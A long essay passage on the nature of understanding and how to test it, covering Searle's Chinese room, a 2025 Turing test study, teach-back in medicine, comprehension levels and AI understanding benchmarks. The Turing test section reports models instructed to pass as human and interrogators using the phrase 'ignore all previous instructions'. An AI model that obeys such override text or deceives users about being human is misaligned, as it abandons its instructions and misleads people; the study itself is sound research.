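In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle published an argument against a much wider class of machines. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a book of rules in English. People outside pass in a story in Chinese, followed by questions about it. The rules tell him which symbols to pass back out, identifying them only by shape. Suppose the story is about a man who is served a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. When someone asks whether the man ate the hamburger, Searle passes out the symbols for "no" without knowing that anyone has mentioned food. To the people outside, his answers are as good as a native speaker's.

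The argument runs as follows:

1. The man in the room carries out a program that produces the right replies in Chinese.
2. He does not understand Chinese.
3. A computer running the same program would have nothing relevant to understanding that he lacks.
4. So running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese, and the same goes for any other program.

Counting conversations doesn't answer the Chinese room argument, because the rules can be as compact and general as you like. The best-known objection, the systems reply, accepts that the man doesn't understand Chinese but denies that he corresponds to the computer. He does only the work of its processor. The computer corresponds to the whole system of man, rule book, notes and baskets, and that system may understand Chinese even though he doesn't, just as a person understands English though none of her neurons does.

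Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle also accused his critics of assuming what they needed to prove, since their only reason for saying the system understands is that it gives the right replies.

If you ask the man who has memorised the book what the Chinese notice at the station says about the 7:40, he writes a correct answer when asked in Chinese but has no idea when asked in English. A defender of the systems reply can say that there are now two minds in one head, and that the one that speaks English can't report on the other. Searle has not excluded this, because what is true of the man need not be true of everything that goes on in him. But this shows only that the system *might* understand. Showing that it does requires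 an account of understanding that the system satisfies, and Searle would reject any account on which understanding consisted only in running the right program.

The scale of the task is another reason not to rely on the example too much. To produce one word, or part of a word, Llama-3.1-405B does roughly one multiplication for each of its 405 billion numbers. A man doing one multiplication a second would need nearly 13,000 years. We find it obvious that Searle wouldn't understand Chinese because we picture him with a book and some baskets, and it is harder to have a reliable opinion about a system of the real size. Shieber is blunter and says the argument rests on "an article of faith that is too woolly to argue against".

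If Searle is right, his argument threatens more accounts than Blockhead does. By following the rules, the man could build and revise a model of the railway's week in symbols that mean nothing to him, so having a model would not be enough for understanding either. The ability account fares better, because the man can do very little of what the traveller can do. Given the station notice in Chinese, he would answer every question about it correctly and still wait on the platform on Saturday morning. But if some of the symbols he receives came from a camera, and some of those he passes out controlled a robot's arms and legs, the robot could stay at home on Saturdays. The man would still have no idea what he was doing, so the ability theorist would need the systems reply.

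Searle's Chinese room argument fits best with the view that understanding is a conscious experience. We are sure the man doesn't understand Chinese for much the same reason we are sure Jack doesn't understand the French news. Searle said that the program lacks intentionality, the property of being *about* something. Shieber notes Daniel Dennett's objection that Searle really meant consciousness.

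### Five minutes with a stranger

Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the right player after five minutes of questioning. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the test with 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

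Each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, on a split screen, and after at most five minutes said which one was human. Participants swapped roles over eight rounds, and Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games. The systems were ELIZA and the language models GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Llama-3.1-405B. A built-in delay imitated the time a person takes to read and type.

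Every language model received instructions to convince the interrogator that it was human, along with some recent news. GPT-4.5 and Llama also played a second version with the persona of a quiet nineteen-year-old who liked video games, used some slang, left out full stops and usually answered in fewer than five words. The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator picked the AI system as the human.

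| AI system | Undergraduates | Prolific | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| Llama with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| Llama without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 with its persona to be the human, rather than the real person, in nearly three-quarters of its games, where guessing would give 50%. They weren't just guessing, because they usually identified ELIZA as the machine. In earlier three-player tests with older language models, interrogators had identified the machine more than 90% of the time. Even without the persona, GPT-4.5 and Llama did as well as Turing had predicted, since interrogators picked the right player in only 64% of games with GPT-4.5 and 62% with Llama.

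These results date from early 2025, and AI companies have released much stronger models since. Jones and Bergen suggest that longer games, expert interrogators or prizes for accuracy might make the test harder to pass.

Passing as human is a different achievement from understanding. GPT-4.5's score doubled, from 36% to 73%, when it received the persona, but the model was the same, and leaving out full stops did not double its understanding of English. The instructions also told it not to have wide knowledge of the world. This was useful because interrogators who picked a player as human for *not* knowing something were among the most accurate. In an oral examination, the same ignorance would count against the candidate. The real people presumably understood the questions, yet they lost most of their games to GPT-4.5.

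The interrogators mostly weren't trying to test understanding either. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. This was reasonable for telling a person from a machine, since a model is more likely than a stranger to know the answer to a chess problem. Saying something bizarre, or telling the player to ignore all previous instructions, worked better. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it was unhelpful, and one said, "I don't think AI would be so rude".

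Jones and Bergen call the test a measure of humanlikeness. They argue that a model can't win by tricks of style alone, because it has to seem more human than a particular real person each time. But a real person who chats for five minutes about the weather shows very little of what she understands, so beating her doesn't take much understanding. Turing's questions about the sonnet would have tested understanding better, and an examiner could ask them without requiring the machine to pass as human.

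### Saying it back

An examiner may also fail to ask about what a person has misunderstood. One way round this is to have the person restate the whole thing. In the early 1950s the American psychotherapist Carl Rogers proposed a rule that each person in an argument must restate what the last speaker thinks and feels, to that speaker's satisfaction, before making their own point.

The judge in this test has the great advantage of knowing what she meant. But a restatement can be correct without showing much understanding. "So there's no 7:40 on Saturdays" is a fair restatement of the station notice, and someone could say it while thinking of the evening train. The judge may also accept a vague or flattering restatement. A follow-up question would often reveal the problem, but Rogers's rule doesn't require one.

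Doctors and nurses use a more practical version called teach-back. A nurse asks the patient to explain in his own words how he will take his tablets at home, instead of asking "Do you understand?" If he gets it wrong, she explains it another way and asks again, so she can correct misunderstandings as well as detect them.

For *Closing the Loop* (2003), Dean Schillinger and colleagues recorded 38 doctors talking to 74 patients with diabetes who found health information hard to read. The doctors introduced something new in 61 visits, but checked whether patients had remembered or understood it in only 12 of those visits, and for only 15 of 124 new ideas. The odds of better than average blood sugar control were about nine times as high for patients whose doctors checked. However, the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.1 to 75, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, and doctors who check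 may also be better doctors in other ways.

Richard Griffey and colleagues avoided that second difficulty in a randomised trial published in 2015. They gave emergency patients with similar reading difficulties either teach-back or the usual instructions before they went home. The patients who had teach-back understood more about their medicines, how to look after themselves and their follow-up appointments. But they did not rate their own understanding higher than the other patients did, so people's ratings were a poor guide, as with Rozenblit and Keil's zips.

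Restating a view you reject is harder. In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed an ideological Turing test, in which you answer questions as your political opponents would, and real opponents try to tell your answers from those of people on their own side. Passing doesn't require agreement, so the historian of Nazism could pass. The test is more demanding than Rogers's rule, because you have to say what your opponents would think about questions they haven't yet answered for you.

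Jesse Graham, Brian Nosek and Jonathan Haidt ran a related study, *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (2012), with a questionnaire and no judges. They asked 2,212 Americans about moral concerns such as compassion, loyalty and respect for authority, and had them answer either for themselves or as a typical liberal or a typical conservative would. Participants generally knew which side cared more about which concern, but they exaggerated the differences, and liberals were the least accurate. Participants also exaggerated how extreme their own side was. This is a problem for Caplan's test, because a judge with an exaggerated picture of her own side might accept a caricature and reject an accurate answer.

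A test of this kind can also work for a specialist subject. Harry Collins, a sociologist who had spent decades among physicists searching for gravitational waves, answered questions about their field in 2006. Nine researchers in the field compared his answers with those of a gravitational-wave physicist. Seven couldn't tell which were which, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist. He had clearly learned a great deal about the subject by talking to people who worked on it. But he didn't claim he could do their mathematics, and a question that called for a calculation might have shown that he wasn't a physicist.

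## Levels and degrees of understanding

We might say that Harry Collins understood gravitational-wave physics at one level and not at another. Linguists, psychologists and teachers have drawn up several lists of such levels. The lists are easy to confuse because each runs from slight understanding to impressive understanding. But in some, the levels describe how far one person has got with a single message, in others what a reader has in mind after reading a text, and in others how well someone understands a whole subject.

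### From noticing a message to taking it up

In *Using Language* (1996), Herbert Clark describes four things a speaker and a hearer do together. The speaker makes a sound and the hearer attends to it. He presents some words and she identifies them. He means something by the words and she recognises what he means. Finally, he proposes something, such as that she answer his question, and she considers whether to go along with it.

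The Swedish linguist Jens Allwood and his colleagues gave nearly the same list in 1992, when they asked what listeners tell speakers with nods and sounds like "m". On their account, a listener can show whether she is willing and able to stay in contact, perceive what the speaker says, understand it, and react to it, for instance by believing it.

The same steps apply to the notice that reads "The 7:40 train does not run on Saturdays."

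| Level | What she can do | What she can't do yet | Question that separates this level from the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Say that there is a notice on the board | Say which words are on it | "What are the words?" |
| Identifying the words | Read the notice out | Say which train it is about, or what that means for tomorrow | "Can I catch the 7:40 tomorrow morning?" |
| Grasping what is meant | Tell another passenger that there is no 7:40 tomorrow | Say what she will do about it | "How will you get to town on Saturday?" |
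| Taking up what is proposed | Decide to look for a bus, or decide not to bother | Say why the train doesn't run, unless she knows more about the railway | |

The man beside the traveller can't read English, so he has only seen that there is a notice. A Polish visitor who knows how English spelling works but knows few English words could read it aloud to a passenger who has lost her glasses. He still couldn't tell her whether to come back in the morning.

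Clark says that people can complete these steps only from the bottom up. Evidence that someone has completed a later step is therefore also evidence that she has completed the earlier ones. If the traveller mutters "I'll have to get the bus", we can assume she saw the board. When something goes wrong, the hearer's question usually shows how far she got. "What?" suggests that she noticed somebody speaking. "The seven what?" suggests that she missed a word, and "Morning or evening?" suggests that she caught every word but doesn't know which train the speaker means.

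This evidence is good but not perfect, because a response is evidence of the earlier steps only if it fits what the speaker meant. When the traveller's husband offered to pick her up on Saturday night, he was already responding to what he thought she wanted, but he had the wrong train in mind.

Someone who takes up a proposal probably doesn't understand it better than someone who merely grasps it. A man who reads a notice while sheltering from the rain can understand it perfectly well without making any plans. Allwood seems right to separate a listener's attitude from her understanding in his list. So the list mainly grades the success of a communication, and understanding is one stage of that. Volosinov would disagree with the separation, since he measured the depth of understanding by the words a listener answers with.

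### What a reader takes away from a text

The American psychologist Walter Kintsch was interested in what people have in memory after they read something. Kintsch and van Dijk (1978), in *Toward a Model of Text Comprehension and Production*, proposed that readers build up the meaning of a text in cycles, because working memory can hold only a little at a time, and that they also reduce it to its gist. In 1983 the two men distinguished three levels of memory for a text, which Wolfe and Bowdle (2024), in *Textbase and situation model representations as educational constructs*, describe:

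- The surface form is the exact wording.
- The textbase is what the text states, organised as the text organises it.
- The situation model is the reader's picture of what the text is about, which draws on what she already knew.

Suppose the notice has its second line, "Passengers for the hospital should take the 8:05." A man with an excellent visual memory and no English could have only the surface form. He could copy out the notice from memory and spot a change from "does not run" to "will not run". But he couldn't say whether "There is no 7:40 on Saturdays" would mean the same as the first line, which anyone with a textbase could do.

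The friend's photograph of the notice from an unnamed station gives the traveller little more than a textbase. She can say which train doesn't run, on which day, and which train hospital passengers should take. But she can't answer if somebody asks, "My appointment at the hospital is at half past eight on Saturday. Will I be on time?" At her own station she knows that the journey takes 35 minutes, so the 8:05 arrives at 8:40 and the answer is no. The question therefore tests whether a reader has a situation model or only a textbase.

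The boundary between these two levels isn't sharp. Kintsch and Rawson point out that readers often have to draw simple inferences just to connect one sentence with the next, such as working out what a pronoun refers to. The second line of the notice doesn't mention Saturdays, so a reader who takes its advice to apply to Saturdays has already used a little of what she knows about why railways put up such notices.

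Kintsch's levels also differ from Clark's in that the traveller, who must identify the words to grasp the notice, can later forget them and keep the situation model. In 1990 Kintsch and three colleagues tested people's memory for short texts after delays of up to four days. Memory for the wording disappeared, memory for what the text had stated weakened, and memory for the situation held up well. So someone who does badly on the lower levels may simply have read the notice a few days earlier.

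People also mistake a new sentence for one they heard when both describe the same situation. In an experiment by John Bransford, Richard Barclay and Jeffery Franks (1972), participants heard sentences such as "Three turtles rested on a floating log, and a fish swam beneath them." Afterwards, many thought they had heard that the fish swam beneath *it*. If the turtles are on the log, a fish that swims beneath them also swims beneath the log. People rarely made this mistake when the turtles had been *beside* the log. Those who made it after hearing that the turtles were on the log had understood the sentence well, but they would have lost marks on a test of its exact wording.

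Teachers who want to know which level a student has reached therefore have to choose their questions carefully. Wolfe and Bowdle think that essays and open short-answer questions are often better for testing the situation model, while multiple-choice, true/false and fill-in-the-blank questions are often better for testing the textbase. They allow for exceptions, and the appointment question is one, since its answer is yes or no. They also report that students judge their own understanding more accurately some time after studying. By then the textbase has faded, so students can no longer mistake memory of the page for understanding of the subject.

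### When a worse text works better

*Are Good Texts Always Better?*, published in 1996 by Danielle McNamara, Eileen Kintsch, Nancy Butler Songer and Walter Kintsch, gives evidence that what helps a reader with one of these does not always help her with the others. This suggests that they are not simply higher and lower levels of one thing.

In the first experiment, junior high school students read one of three versions of a biology text, then wrote down what they could remember, answered questions, and sorted key words into groups. They did better with a text that had a clear overall structure, and with one that explained more.

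The second experiment used the same kinds of test and four versions of a text about heart disease. One version made the connections between neighbouring sentences clearer by replacing pronouns with nouns and adding words like "because". Another made the overall structure clearer with headings and with sentences that tied each paragraph to the topic. A third did both, and the fourth did neither. The researchers also measured how much the students already knew and compared those who knew more with those who knew less. This made eight combinations of text and knowledge level, so each comparison used only part of the sample.

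Students who knew little about the subject learned more from the text with the most help. Those who knew more did better at drawing inferences, solving new problems and sorting the key words when they read the text with the least help. That text gave them no advantage on questions it answered directly, and they remembered more from a version with more help.

The researchers explain this by suggesting that gaps in a text make a knowledgeable reader infer the missing connections. Suppose a text says that a baby has a hole between the two sides of the heart and that the baby tires easily, without connecting the two. A student who knows what the heart does can work out the connection, and ends up with a better situation model than if the text had stated it. Without that knowledge, the student is left with two separate facts.

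In an experiment that Suzanne Mannes and Walter Kintsch published in 1987, some readers first studied an outline organised like the text they were about to read, and others studied one organised differently. Readers given the matching outline remembered the text better, while those given the mismatched one were better at using it to solve problems.

But later work suggests that the benefit of a sparse text is narrower than it first seemed. In 2007 Tenaha O'Reilly and McNamara tested 143 college students and found the benefit only among knowledgeable students who were weaker readers. Knowledgeable students who read well did better with the clearer text. This pattern appeared in questions about what the text stated, not in the inference questions, where the 1996 explanation would lead one to expect it. So it is fairly safe to say that recall and deeper understanding do not always go together,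 but it is less clear which readers will benefit from a harder text.

In *how less clarity could improve active processing*, Mercado (2022) suggests that, depending on students' background knowledge, educational authors might use fewer words like "therefore" so that students draw the connections themselves. But a textbook usually has readers with both more and less background knowledge, and leaving out these words could most hurt the understanding of those who know least.

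### Command of a subject

The Australian educational psychologists John Biggs and Kevin Collis wanted a way to grade answers by their structure rather than by the number of correct facts in them. Their scheme, from *Evaluating the Quality of Learning* (1982), is called SOLO, short for "structure of the observed learning outcome", and has five levels. Suppose an examiner asks trainee railway managers why the 7:40 doesn't run on Saturdays. Their answers might be:

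1. "Because it's a weekday train." This misses the point by saying the same thing over again (prestructural).
2. "Because the school is shut." This gives one relevant fact (unistructural).
3. "The school is shut, offices are shut, and there are fewer drivers on Saturdays." This gives several facts without connecting them (multistructural).
4. "Most people on the 7:40 are pupils or office workers, so on Saturdays it would be nearly empty, and the few drivers on duty are more use on the shopping trains." This connects the facts into one explanation (relational).
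5. "A railway has to put its drivers where the passengers are, so I'd expect trains in a factory town to thin out during the works holiday. A railway that had to serve remote villages might run the train anyway." This goes beyond the case to a general principle and its limits (extended abstract).

The scheme is useful because someone who gives the third answer may know more facts than someone who gives the fourth, yet the fourth is plainly the better explanation. Biggs and Collis said they were classifying answers rather than students. The same trainee might give a relational answer about trains and a unistructural one about tickets, or do worse on a different day. A memorised answer could still get the top grade, so an examiner would need follow-up questions to rule out memorisation.

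Roger Schank, an American AI researcher, proposed a spectrum instead of separate levels in *Explanation Patterns* (1986). "Making sense" is at one end, as when a program reads a news story and produces a reasonable summary. "Cognitive understanding" is in the middle. A program with this kind of understanding might read reports of plane crashes, compare a new crash with earlier ones, and work out what could have caused it. "Complete empathy" is at the far end, and people come closest to it with someone whose experiences and feelings they share. Schank thought computers could reach cognitive understanding but would lack the experiences needed for complete empathy.

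The spectrum covers understanding of two different things. A diagnosis takes more understanding of the crash than a summary does, but empathy takes understanding of a person. A crash investigator can understand why a wing came off as well as anyone without sharing anybody's feelings, and a widow's closest friend may empathise with her completely without knowing what caused the crash.

Philosophers have usually listed several dimensions along which someone can understand a subject better or worse, and four come up often. A controller who knows about fares as well as signals has more *breadth* than one who knows only signals. *Depth* is how far her explanations go, such as whether she can say why the rules for signals are as they are. (Queloz and Beckmann's measure of compression is meant to make depth exact, and Beckmann and Queloz have proposed three tiers of understanding for language models.)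 *Accuracy* is how close her beliefs are to the truth. Her understanding is *robust* if she can still use it when something unusual happens, such as a flood.

*Explicating objectual understanding* instead holds that a person must be sufficiently committed to a theory to understand a subject by means of it. Given that commitment, she understands the subject better the more she can use the theory, the better the theory fits the facts, and the better justified her commitment is. The commitment requirement applies only to understanding a subject by means of a theory, not to understanding the theory itself. A historian can therefore understand astrology without believing it, though she doesn't understand *people's characters* by means of it.

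It is less obvious how accurate someone has to be to understand a subject. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, in which a second grader thinks that humans descended from apes. On the more sophisticated view in Elgin's example, humans and the other great apes descended from a common ancestor that wasn't strictly an ape, so the child's central belief is false. Yet she seems to understand evolution better than a child who thinks that humans didn't evolve at all. Elgin concludes that someone can understand a subject to some degree even if one of her central beliefs about it is false. One could reply that the child understands the true belief contained in her false one, that humans descended from something like an ape, but accuracy has to come in degrees on either account.

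### Is there one scale?

People often make comparisons such as "Susan understands the operation of the machine better than Angela." *understanding attributions* uses the term "comparative judgment problem" for the question of what makes such a sentence true. The answer isn't simple, because the ranking often differs from one dimension of understanding to another.

Suppose two people, A and B, apply for a railway job, and an examiner asks each of them ten routine questions ("When is the next train to town?") and ten novel ones ("The bridge is closed. How would you get everyone home?"). A correctly answers 9 of the routine questions and 2 of the novel ones, while B correctly answers 6 of each.

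If the job is in the ticket office, where 80% of the work is routine, the examiner might give routine questions a weight of 0.8 and novel ones a weight of 0.2. Then

A scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

B scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.60

and A is ahead. In the control room most of the work is dealing with surprises, so the weights might be 0.4 and 0.6. Then

A scores 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48

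B scores 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.60

and B is ahead. If *w* is the weight of the routine questions, A's score is 0.2 + 0.7*w*. This equals B's 0.60 when *w* is 4/7, or about 0.57, so the ranking changes at that point. None of the answers has changed, only the examiner's view of what matters.

This doesn't mean that every comparison depends on the weights. If C answers 7 of each kind, he beats B whatever the weights are, because he did better on both. What we have is a partial ordering, in which some people are ahead of others on every count and other pairs have no order until somebody chooses weights. (Ten questions is also not many. Someone with a 60% chance of getting each question right will get four or fewer out of ten about one time in six, so a sensible examiner would ask more before turning B down.)

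Understanding shows in answers to routine questions as well as novel ones. If only novel questions counted, nobody could show any understanding by explaining familiar things correctly. B gets four routine questions in ten wrong, and it would be strange to say that he understands the timetable well when he so often sends people to the wrong train. Still, A may have learned the job only by rote. Wolfe and Bowdle describe research in which students practised mathematics problems either grouped by type or mixed. Grouped practice gave strong performance on the practice problems, but mixed practice gave better results on new problems and after a week or more. A may have had the grouped kind.

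Understanding can vary in kind as well as in degree. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023), a paper about explanations of what AI systems do, distinguishes "enabledness", or knowing how to do or decide something, from "comprehension", its term for knowing that something is so. Each ranges from shallow to deep. A signalman might be able to bring trains safely through a busy junction without much idea of how the equipment works, while an engineer who designed the equipment might be unable to direct the trains safely. Which of them understands the junction better depends on what the understanding is needed for.

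### How much is enough?

We often say that someone understands something without saying how well. If understanding comes in degrees, we need some idea of how much is enough. According to *Explicating objectual understanding*, the threshold depends on the context. Christoph Kelp separately suggested in 2015 that someone understands a phenomenon outright if she is close enough to understanding it completely that she would probably succeed at whatever task the context calls for.

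The standard for "understands" varies with context, much as the standard for "tall" does. A boy of 1.6 metres may be tall for his class and short for a basketball team, though his height is the same. Similarly, a passenger can truly say that the traveller understands the timetable, because the traveller can find her way from any station to any other. The head of planning can agree about what the traveller can do and still truly say that she doesn't understand the timetable, because she couldn't move one train without causing a collision.

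However, people don't always talk as if the threshold moved. The Internet Encyclopedia gives the example of a student who gets a disappointing grade and decides that she never understood the subject, as she had thought she did. The encyclopedia uses this to argue that understanding requires some truth, but it also seems to be a problem for the idea that the threshold moves, because the student takes back her earlier judgment instead of saying that she met last month's standard but not today's.

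A defender can answer that the student's standard has stayed the same, and the exam has shown her that she never met it. That answer works well for the student, but less well for the traveller if she gets a job in the planning department. After a week there she may well say, "I thought I understood the timetable", though she could do everything she used to mean by it. Basketball players don't say, "I thought I was tall", when they join a taller team. The traveller may only be exaggerating, but it seems more likely that people have a rough idea of understanding a subject *properly*, which varies less freely than the idea of being tall.

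The notice, by contrast, contains so little that an ordinary reader understands nearly all of it, so "How well does she understand it?" sounds like an odd question. This is probably why understanding a sentence, unlike understanding economics, feels all-or-nothing.

A low threshold also can't excuse every mistake. If the two tourists who thought that "Saturdays" meant Sundays had been planning to travel on a Tuesday, they would have succeeded at everything their context required, but they would still have misunderstood the notice. Kelp would have to say that the relevant tasks include answering questions about Saturdays, even if nobody is going to ask. Elgin's second grader is better off than the tourists, because her mistake is close to the truth and theirs is about the wrong day.

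### Comprehension made of competences

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that understanding comes in degrees, down to the simplest cases. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he argues that competence can exist without comprehension. Termites build impressive castles without a plan or an architect, and Turing's machines do arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is. Dennett thought that comprehension, where it exists, is built out of competences, rather than being a further ingredient that makes them work. This reverses the common assumption that people are competent because they comprehend what they are doing.

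Dennett returned over many years to the example of a small child who says, "Daddy is a doctor." She may know that her father makes sick people better, and that if he is a doctor then he isn't a baker. She probably doesn't know what an unqualified or fake doctor would be. There are many other things that she can or can't yet do with the sentence, and she will learn to do more of them over the years. Dennett thinks that she half understands it now, or "sorta" understands it, as he liked to say, and that there will be no day on which she starts to understand it for real.

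To show why we shouldn't look for such a day, Dennett borrowed an argument from the philosopher David Sanford:

1. Every mammal has a mammal for a mother.
2. If there have been any mammals at all, there has been only a finite number of them.
3. But if there has been even one mammal, then by the first premise there has been an infinite number.
4. So there have never been any mammals.

If every mammal must have a mammal for a mother, there can never have been any mammals, since the line of mothers can't go back forever. The usual response to this absurd conclusion is to look for a first mammal, whose mother wasn't one, but Dennett thinks this is a waste of time. Reptile-like animals gave way to mammals over a very long period, and the animals in between were sort of mammals. Similarly, if nothing that understands could be made of parts that don't, then nothing would understand anything, unless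 the parts of a person's brain understand things too. It is better to say that a person consists of parts that do a little of what she does, that these consist of simpler parts, and so on down to parts that a machine could replace. Wittgenstein made a similar point about a pupil learning to continue a number series. He said that nobody can state how far the pupil must get before he has mastered it.

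This refutes one bad argument, but it doesn't show that every competence is a small amount of comprehension. Half a bridge doesn't carry people half as well as a whole one, and similarly, a child who has learned only to make the sound "Daddy is a doctor" may not understand it even slightly, though she has done something necessary for saying it with understanding. "Sorta understands" also seems too generous for the porter who shakes his head on Fridays. Dennett's view is more convincing about the child who knows that a doctor isn't a baker, because she can already use the sentence in some of the ways adults do, such as to rule something out.

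Dennett's view also doesn't rank the competences by importance, so it doesn't help us choose between A and B. But if he is right, once we know everything the child can do with "Daddy is a doctor", and how well she would cope with fake doctors and retired ones, there is no further fact about whether she *really* understands it. Bourget would say there is, because she might or might not have the right experience. A model theorist would at least want to know how she does it, because a child who had somehow memorised an answer about every kind of doctor would have all the competences on the list.

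## Testing whether AI systems can use what they can explain

Asking a child one question about doctors shows very little of what the child can do with "Daddy is a doctor." If understanding is an ability, or a set of abilities like the six that Hills lists, a tester has to find its limits. Testing a language model is harder than testing a child, because the model's training text may contain thousands of explanations of whatever the tester asks about.

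### Connected questions, new cases and small changes

Suppose Ruth and Tom take an exam on twenty concepts, with four questions on each. One question asks for a definition, and the other three ask them to use the concept. Both get 60 of the 80 questions right. Ruth answers every question correctly for fifteen concepts and none for the other five. Tom defines all twenty concepts correctly but gets one of the three usage questions wrong for each. We would say that Ruth understands fifteen of the concepts, but it is hard to say that Tom fully understands any. Because their total marks are the same, an examiner can see this difference only by asking several questions about each concept and looking at the answers together.

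The questions also have to be ones a candidate can't answer from memory or by a shortcut. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in one word, which changes what a pronoun refers to. For example, a tree crashes through a roof, and the owner has to get it *removed* or *repaired*. Researchers hoped that a system would need to know something about trees and roofs to tell what "it" was. But Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* points out that text about repairing roofs is much more common than text about repairing trees, so a model could pick the right answer from that association alone.

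A tester can also change a question slightly and see whether the answer changes when it should. A good test includes both changes that should alter the answer, such as a different day on the station notice, and changes that shouldn't, such as new paint. The porter who always shakes his head would pass a test that only repainted the notice, and a man who changed his answer whenever the board looked different would pass a test that only changed the day.

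*WIQA* (Tandon, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2019) is a set of about 40,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question comes with a paragraph about a process such as beach erosion, and asks whether some change, such as stormy weather, would increase something, decrease it or make no difference. Some of the changes affect steps that the paragraph mentions, some take common sense to connect with it, and some are irrelevant. The best models of the time got 73.8% right, against 96.3% for people. That gap isn't evidence about models seven years later, but the design is still good.

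### What, why and what if

Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, propose a larger test on the same principle. One of the group is Henk de Regt, who separated the feeling of understanding from understanding itself. They hold that scientific understanding is an ability to do certain things, and that the degree to which someone understands a phenomenon depends on how far she:

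1. has a sufficiently complete representation of it;
2. can produce explanations of it that are consistent and fit the evidence;
3. can work out correctly how it would be different in a broad range of other circumstances.

"Representation" here seems to mean access to the relevant information, since looking something up on the internet counts as meeting this condition. The word is surprising from people who reject the view that understanding is an inner representation.

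Each condition has its own kind of question. Take a weight bouncing on a spring:

| Kind of question | Example | What a good answer takes |
|---|---|---|
| What-question | "How long does one bounce take?" | Finding information |
| Why-question | "Why does this weight bounce more slowly than that one?" | Putting information together into an explanation |
| W-question | "What would happen if the spring were four times as stiff?" | Using the explanation in a case that isn't in front of you |

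A mass m on a spring of stiffness k takes T = 2π√(m/k) to bounce once. Making k four times as large halves T, so a candidate who has memorised the formula can answer the question about the stiffer spring. The formula doesn't help if the examiner asks what would happen if the spring broke, because the candidate then has to know when it applies. Barman and colleagues recommend asking both sorts of w-question. They also suggest varying the contrast in why-questions, because someone who has memorised why patient A recovered *rather than patient B* may not be able to say why he recovered *with this treatment rather than that one*.

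A reviewer suggested that w-questions, which ask what would happen if things were different, would be enough on their own to test understanding. Barman and colleagues replied that someone who can't answer them may still be able to explain the phenomenon, and that this is a less sophisticated kind of understanding. A test with only w-questions would give that person the same mark as someone who knew nothing.

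The paper proposes having scientists in each field write the questions, keeping the answers off the internet and giving some questions more weight than others. It acknowledges that it is hard to say what score is enough, and that models, partly because companies train them to please users, may give vague answers that are hard to mark. It reports no test results.

*A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025) extends what-if questions to technology, where an examiner can also ask what would happen if someone changed the design of a device. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) introduces 220 what-if questions with no single correct conclusion, of which 113 concern science and engineering, 79 the humanities and social sciences, and 28 a mixture. Each question has its own marking guide, and the score depends partly on whether the answer traces a believable chain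 of causes. This seems the only sensible way to mark a what-if question about history, though it makes the reliability of the marks depend on the quality of the guide.

Barman and colleagues say we should assess machines on the same principles as people, whom we examine without looking inside their heads. But an exam that works well for people may work badly for a machine.

### Why the same exam may not work

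Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) state the problem mathematically in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They define a haiku, for example, as a three-line poem with five, seven and five syllables. For a concept like this, X is the set of all pieces of text that bear on it, including possible examples and definitions. An *interpretation* is a function f that labels each text in X as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f\*.

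Of the vastly many incorrect interpretations, people hold only a few. Somebody might think that the middle line has eight syllables, that any three lines will do, or that a haiku has to be about nature. Call the set of interpretations that people can have F_h. If these three mistakes were the only ones people made, F_h would contain four interpretations, including the correct one, and an examiner could tell them apart with two poems. The table shows which poems count as haikus under each interpretation. The last column is for an imaginary machine that always counts a hyphenated word as one syllable.

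| Poem | Correct | "5-8-5" | "Any three lines" | "About nature" | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 5-8-5, about a frog | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| B: 5-7-5, about a tax return | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| C: 5-7-5, about a frog, with the word "half-asleep" | yes | no | yes | yes | no |

Anyone who rejects A and accepts B must have the correct interpretation, because each of the three human mistakes leads to a wrong answer on at least one of the two poems. Neither poem is enough alone. A and B therefore form a keystone set. In general, S is a keystone set if any f in F_h that agrees with f\* on everything in S must be f\*, and no smaller subset of S guarantees this.

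The machine also rejects A and accepts B, but it gets C wrong. It is still confused, even though it passed a test that no confused person could pass. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after Potemkin's villages, which were supposedly only façades, and they call C a potemkin.

They conclude that a keystone set is a valid test for language models if F_l, the set of interpretations that models can have, equals F_h, meaning that models can misunderstand the concept in exactly the ways people can. The test would also work if models made only some of the mistakes that people make, or if they made strange mistakes that A and B happened to catch. But the examiner chose A and B with people's mistakes in mind, so she has no reason to expect them to catch other mistakes.

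### Defining and using

To find out whether real models had potemkin understanding, Mancoridis and colleagues chose 32 concepts. Twelve came from literature, nine from game theory and eleven from the psychology of bias. They took a correct definition as their keystone, on the grounds that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands what one is. Seven models defined each concept, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts in three ways:

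- **Classifying:** saying whether something was an example of the concept. For the biases, the examples were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and psychologists had judged which biases each post showed.
- **Generating:** producing an example that met certain conditions, such as one about friendship that used dialogue and included the word "gravity".
- **Editing:** changing something so that it became an example or stopped being one, for instance by filling a gap in a haiku.

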